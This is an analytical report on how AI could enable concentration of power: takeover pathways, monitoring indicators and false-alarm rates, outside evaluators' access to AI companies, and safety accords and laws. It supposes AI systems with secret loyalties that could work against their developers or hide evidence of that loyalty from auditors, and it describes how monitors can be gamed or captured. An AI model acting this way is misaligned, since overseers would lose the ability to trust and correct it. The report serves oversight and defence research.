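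Governments can also restrict a company without buying anything from it. On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers, and restored them after the government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

### Why keeping power takes more than gaining it

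A ruler who wants to keep power permanently has to block every way of removing him, because even small dangers add up over time. Suppose a regime faces five dangers, such as a revolt by colleagues, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion, and each independently has a 10% chance of ending it in any decade. The regime has a 59% chance of surviving for ten years but only about a 0.5% chance of surviving for a century. If AI removed four of the five dangers, its chance of lasting a century would rise to 35%, so the remaining danger would still probably end it within that time.

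Entrenching power therefore requires more conditions than acquiring it, but a ruler who has taken power can meet some of them more easily. The German army swore a personal oath to Hitler only after he was in office. A ruler with a state's money and police could likewise replace his remaining human officials with AI one department at a time. Entrenchment may therefore be much more likely after a successful takeover than it looked beforehand.

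Other conditions are harder for a sole ruler to control. Foreign states could attack him or support his opponents. His death would also endanger the regime, unless AI systems went on enforcing his wishes, as 80,000 Hours suggests they might. Even then, he could not correct them if they misunderstood him. If several people ruled together, they would also have to avoid turning on each other.

An enormous lead in AI is the best candidate for a single mechanism that could make every check on power fail. 80,000 Hours describes an "overwhelming cognitive advantage", in which one actor's AI is so much better than everyone else's that it can persuade others to give up power or quickly build a secret army. The same AI might then defeat foreign rivals and run an economy without human workers.

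No actor currently has such a lead. With a lead of a few months, such as those measured in 2026, a ruler would still face rivals with similar AI, and the other checks on him would have to fail, for partly separate reasons, before he could concentrate power. For AI roughly like today's, the evidence therefore better supports the view that several conditions must come together. The case for a single mechanism depends on AI research speeding up so much that one actor leaves all the others far behind.

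### Measures that move the danger elsewhere

A measure that blocks one route to concentrated power can open another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight, which could make it harder for a company's executives to seize power but easier for officials. Similarly, the law used against Anthropic gives the military a power it needs, to reject unreliable suppliers, but a president could use the same power to punish a company for refusing an improper request.

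A single national AI project would involve a larger trade-off. Without domestic competitors, its developers would have less reason to rush and neglect safety, and fewer organisations would hold dangerous models. But no rival developers would exist to detect or resist a plot. In the Apex story, the government's single council comes to depend on the companies it was meant to control.

Suppose each of three competing companies has a 4% chance of seizing power. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 11.5%, so a single national project with an 8% chance would seem safer. But if the companies' rivalry cut each one's chance to 2%, the combined probability would fall to 5.9%, and the national project would be more dangerous. Which option is safer depends on how well rivals would restrain each other, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

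Similarly, giving more people access to the best AI narrows its developer's lead but could help someone make a biological weapon. Where wide release is too dangerous, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the most capable systems with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. It also proposes building data centres in democracies other than the United States, so that no single government controls nearly all the computing power.

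Some measures limit both company executives and officials. An audit for secret loyalties can expose tampering by either, if the auditor doesn't report only to the people under suspicion. Requiring approval from several institutions before military AI takes a major action would restrain a president as well as a hacker. It could also slow the response to a real attack, so the rule would need to distinguish defence against an incoming missile from actions such as sending robots into the capital.

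Warning people about the danger could make it worse. 80,000 Hours notes that detailed accounts of how to seize power might prompt someone to try, and that people who expect their rivals to try might act first. It therefore prefers work that would be hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, over detailed studies of how a small group could take over.

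## Which developments to monitor

What to monitor depends on how power would become concentrated. If one mechanism is enough, people should watch for its earliest unavoidable step, because later steps may happen too fast to stop. A coup by automated forces, for example, can't happen until an army relies heavily on AI, which takes years of buying and training.

If several conditions must hold together, people should watch whether all of them are becoming more likely. In the earlier example of three independent conditions with a 30% chance each, halving the chance of any one of them halves the chance that all three hold, from 2.7% to 1.35%, so people should focus on the one that is easiest to prevent. If any one condition were enough on its own, halving the chance of one would lower the risk only from 65.7% to 58.4%.

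Sole command over military AI is probably the easiest condition to prevent. Few forces are automated yet, so requiring several officials to approve major actions would disrupt little now. It would be much harder to impose that rule on a president who already had sole control of a robot army. Keeping human labour necessary would require a far greater sacrifice, because it would mean giving up much of what AI could produce.

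If the conditions share a cause, such as AI that can do nearly all human work, progress towards it is an early warning for all of them, though it doesn't show which will be met first. An enormous lead in AI might be enough to concentrate power by itself, so signs of a runaway lead should be treated as a warning even if the other conditions seem far from being met.

*Causal Power* points out that anyone monitoring gradual disempowerment assumes that people's loss of influence will show up in measurable changes to institutions before it becomes entrenched. That could be wrong, because a ministry whose officials sign whatever an AI system drafts can have the same organisation chart as one whose officials think for themselves.

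### How many indicators should agree

Even a good indicator sometimes changes for unrelated reasons. Suppose someone watches five indicators, each with an independent 10% chance of giving a false alarm in any year. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%

If at least three indicators must agree before anyone raises the alarm, the chance is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.9%

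The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to pick three or four indicators out of five.

The stricter rule would nearly always miss a route to concentrated power that affects only one indicator. The table assumes that a real danger gives each indicator it affects an 80% chance of raising an alarm, while the others still have a 10% chance of a false alarm.

| Indicators that must agree | False alarm in a given year | Chance of an alarm if the danger affects one indicator | Chance of an alarm if it affects all five |
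|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 87% | Over 99% |
| Two | 8% | 29% | 99% |
| Three | 0.9% | 4% | 94% |

People may also stop listening if most alarms are false. If a danger affecting all five indicators were present in 1% of years, about 2% of alarms would be real under the one-indicator rule, compared with 53% under the three-indicator rule.

These figures depend on the false alarms being independent, which they may not be. A recession could reduce revenue from taxes on wages, put young people out of work and bring an authoritarian party to power, all without AI. If the five false alarms always occurred together, every rule would give a false alarm in 10% of years, and requiring several signs to agree would not reduce that rate.

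The response can depend on how many indicators have changed. One might be enough for a legislature to demand documents and question officials, while three could justify a more drastic step, such as suspending a military programme. Developments that are hard to reverse should be an exception. If a government ordered its military AI to obey one official over the law, it would be reckless to wait for two more indicators to change.

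### Indicators for each pathway

The table lists indicators for each of the four mechanisms and for the checks that any of them would have to overcome. The thresholds are judgements because nobody has been able to test them against past cases of AI concentrating power.

| Pathway | What to observe | Who publishes it, and how often | Change that would matter | How early it would show | Visible from outside? |
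|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated force | Whom military AI obeys when an order is unlawful | Defence ministries, when they revise policy | A rule that puts one person's orders above the law, or leaves the conflict open | Years before a coup | Partly; rules for particular models are mostly secret |
| Automated force | Weapons that can act without an operator's consent | Nobody regularly | Enough under one command to seize a capital | Months to years before | No |
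| Automated force | Limits in contracts between governments and AI developers | Companies and journalists, irregularly | A developer drops a limit under pressure | Months to years before | Partly |
| Governments no longer need people | Share of tax that comes from labour | OECD, yearly; US Treasury, monthly receipts by type of tax | A fall lasting several years that a recession can't explain | Years before | Yes |
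| Governments no longer need people | Workers' share of national income | Statistics agencies, quarterly | A fall much faster than the past trend | Years before | Yes |
| Lasting lead | Gap between a company's internal and released models | Companies and outside evaluators, irregularly | The gap grows from months to a year, or one company's gap far exceeds its rivals' | Months before | Only if the company allows it |
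| Lasting lead | How long one company's released models stay ahead | Epoch AI, after major releases | One company leads for a year and keeps pulling away | Possibly too late | Yes |
| Control of information | Number of AI suppliers advising a government | Procurement records, often updated weekly or monthly | One supplier serves most ministries | Years before | Partly; classified contracts are missing |
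| Control of information | Power to read private messages | Legislatures, with each bill | The state can search messages in bulk without a judge | Months before | Yes, unless the order is secret |
| Weaker checks | Independence of courts | V-Dem, yearly; legislatures and courts, as events happen | New rules on appointing judges, or officials who ignore rulings | Events at once, V-Dem up to 14 months late | Yes |
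| Weaker checks | Independence of auditors | Governments, evaluators and journalists, as events happen | Dismissals, or loss of access or the right to publish | Often early | Partly |

The share of tax revenue that comes from labour is hard to judge from headline figures. Individual income and payroll taxes supply about 84% of American federal revenue, but income tax also covers dividends and profits from selling shares. If AI made shareholders much richer, the 84% could stay the same while the government came to depend less on workers. Tracking this change requires separating wages from investment income, and the detailed American data take about two years to appear.

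New laws and dismissals of officials are visible sooner than changes in yearly ratings of courts and democracy. V-Dem classifies Hungary as an electoral autocracy from 2018, eight years after Viktor Orbán won his two-thirds majority, but the laws he passed with that majority were public from the start. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal departments from within. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

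The public knows least about military and intelligence AI systems, which are the ones that matter most for a coup. American agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, but the defence department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their individual uses.

### Existing efforts

Longview Philanthropy included "situation monitoring" among twelve priorities in its 2026 call for proposals, which closed on 2 July. It wants monitors to follow relations between governments and AI developers, the use of AI in critical government functions, and changes in how developers govern and use their own models. It is especially interested in pressure and agreements that are meant to be secret. It suggests funding legal analysts, or researchers who piece together public information as intelligence agencies do.

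These priorities are more useful for monitoring coups and a lasting lead in AI than the slower loss of people's bargaining power, which statistics agencies already track. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows why the first priority is difficult. The public learned about the department's demands largely because Anthropic refused them, and a company that quietly agreed would have left much less public evidence.

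Another proposal, the AI Power Disparity Index, would describe the power that each of four groups (technology companies, governments, academia and civil society) has over each of the others. For every pair, it would record the resources one side holds, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can influence and by how much, and what each side would give up by pressing or complying. Experts would choose the measurements over several anonymous rounds, as in a Delphi study. In 2025 the index was still a framework without data.

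The index could show companies gaining power over governments, but power might also become extremely concentrated within one of these groups. If a president used AI to replace his officials, the government's power over companies might not change at all, so the index could miss it. Its designers allow for splitting a group into individual actors, which would help. They also warn that a single number for someone's power can mislead. If five components counted equally and one rose by 50 points while the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 10.

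Forecasting questions can make people say exactly what they expect. The Compact Institute plans to attach measurable quantities and forecasting questions to the claims in its maps, using Radiant, a tool from the forecasting organisation Metaculus. But we would learn very little for years from a question about extreme concentration itself. The chance of ten years passing without it would be 90% if the yearly risk were 1%, and still 60% if the risk were 5%, so ten such years would barely help us tell which estimate was right.

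Questions about earlier steps are more useful. For example, anyone could check whether the US defence department has published a rule by the end of 2027 on what its AI must do when a commander's order is unlawful. A question about secret loyalties is much less useful, because it would resolve as "no" whether there were none or nobody had found them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can test released models but not those a company keeps internal. But METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI caused most of the acceleration.

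Public data barely showed this acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Anthropic had finished training three more models between July and October but had released none of them when METR reported in early November. A three-month delay hides about four points of progress on Epoch's index at the usual 16 points a year, and almost eight at nearly twice that speed. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the index's previous record by only five points.

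Outside evaluators can catch a company reading its own indicators too favourably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration in AI development.

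However, the public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. He has a point, though the same details might help rivals catch up and so reduce the danger of a lasting lead.

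In October Anthropic began a separate, closer arrangement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

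OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study one large training run.

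This is still better than the arrangement in June, when METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the time. Apollo may now say when OpenAI's redactions weaken its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The assessments mostly don't examine what matters for concentration of power. Apollo will test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. A model with a secret loyalty to a senior executive might pass, because it would be doing what one of its developers intended. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator looking for a power grab would need to know who can change a model's training, who can use the strongest models without supervision,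 and what governments have asked for.

Evaluators would also have to compare companies to measure a capability lead. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to know how far ahead the leader was.

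Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A critical report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee.

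### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, OpenAI's president, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the agreement is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, although their companies control a large share of the world's AI computing.

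According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December. The companies will form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of December, and adopt minimum standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for the board committees to meet by 31 January.

It will be easy to see whether the companies meet these dates, but harder to judge the quality of the audits. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies will develop the standards themselves. The accord names hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems they shouldn't as its concerns. It would be more useful against concentrated power if auditors also had to check models for secret loyalties and report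 any they found to someone outside the company.

### State laws and whistleblowers

California has gone further than the accord by making some disclosure compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which gives officials some limited information about unreleased models. As enacted in 2025, the law did not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

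California also sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not show an evaluator it works with voluntarily, but only after something has gone wrong.

Employees may learn of these developments before outsiders do. California's law protects staff responsible for managing critical risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. But the law defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage, so an engineer who found that a model was secretly loyal to an executive might not be protected until the model was close to hurting people.

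The law's list of protected recipients also leaves out evaluators and journalists. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account, but staff will probably have fewer conversations if they don't know which ones could get them fired.

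Extending protection to reports about illegitimate seizures of power, and to approved evaluators, would be an easy improvement. It would work best soon, while people still do enough of the work to notice a plot. Longview Philanthropy suggests designing government AI that can itself report illegal requests, but this would help only if the plotters could not change the AI.

### Secrecy and gaming

People who want to hide something can avoid whatever others are known to watch, so it helps to notice when regular information stops. Some companies publish a "warrant canary", a statement that they have not received a certain kind of secret government order. Reddit included one in its 2014 transparency report but not in its 2015 report, which led readers to suspect that it had received such an order. AI developers could regularly state that no government has secretly asked them to change a model's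 loyalties. A government might forbid such statements or force a company to keep making them, so they are no substitute for legal limits on secret orders.

Official statistics can also become less trustworthy. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. The agency kept publishing, but a government that punished officials for unwelcome numbers would eventually make several of the indicators above useless. Private payroll records and tax data from other countries would provide some check.

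An indicator may also become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If regulators penalised AI companies for holding back their best models, a company could give one to a dozen friendly customers and call it released. A rule that a person must approve every strike could similarly be met with a cursory check. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed the report and said that analysts examined targets independently. Both accounts describe human approval, so auditors would learn more by recording how often people reject the AI's suggestions, and by occasionally inserting a wrong one to see whether anyone notices.

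### Monitoring that concentrates power

Monitoring can also give someone too much power. Longview Philanthropy proposes checking models for tampering by computing a hash of their weights and comparing it with a copy in an independent registry. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor could confirm that the model an army is running is the one she examined. But Longview warns that governments could use such mechanisms to control how companies train models. If no one could run an unregistered model, whoever kept the registry could stop a rival or an opposition group from running its model by refusing to register it.

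Logs of AI use carry a similar danger, because a government that could search everyone's logs could find its critics. Relying on one trusted evaluator is also risky. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake or conflict of interest at METR would affect the public's view of two leading developers.

Evaluators increasingly depend on AI. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than people. If the agents came from the company under investigation, a secretly loyal model could help hide evidence of its loyalty.

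Several bodies could hold copies of the registry, with the power to report mismatches but not to forbid models. Judges could decide who searches the logs and for what purpose, and evaluators could check important findings with models from a different developer. These precautions would make monitoring slower and more expensive, but without them, someone trying to seize power might find it easier to take control of the monitors than to avoid detection.
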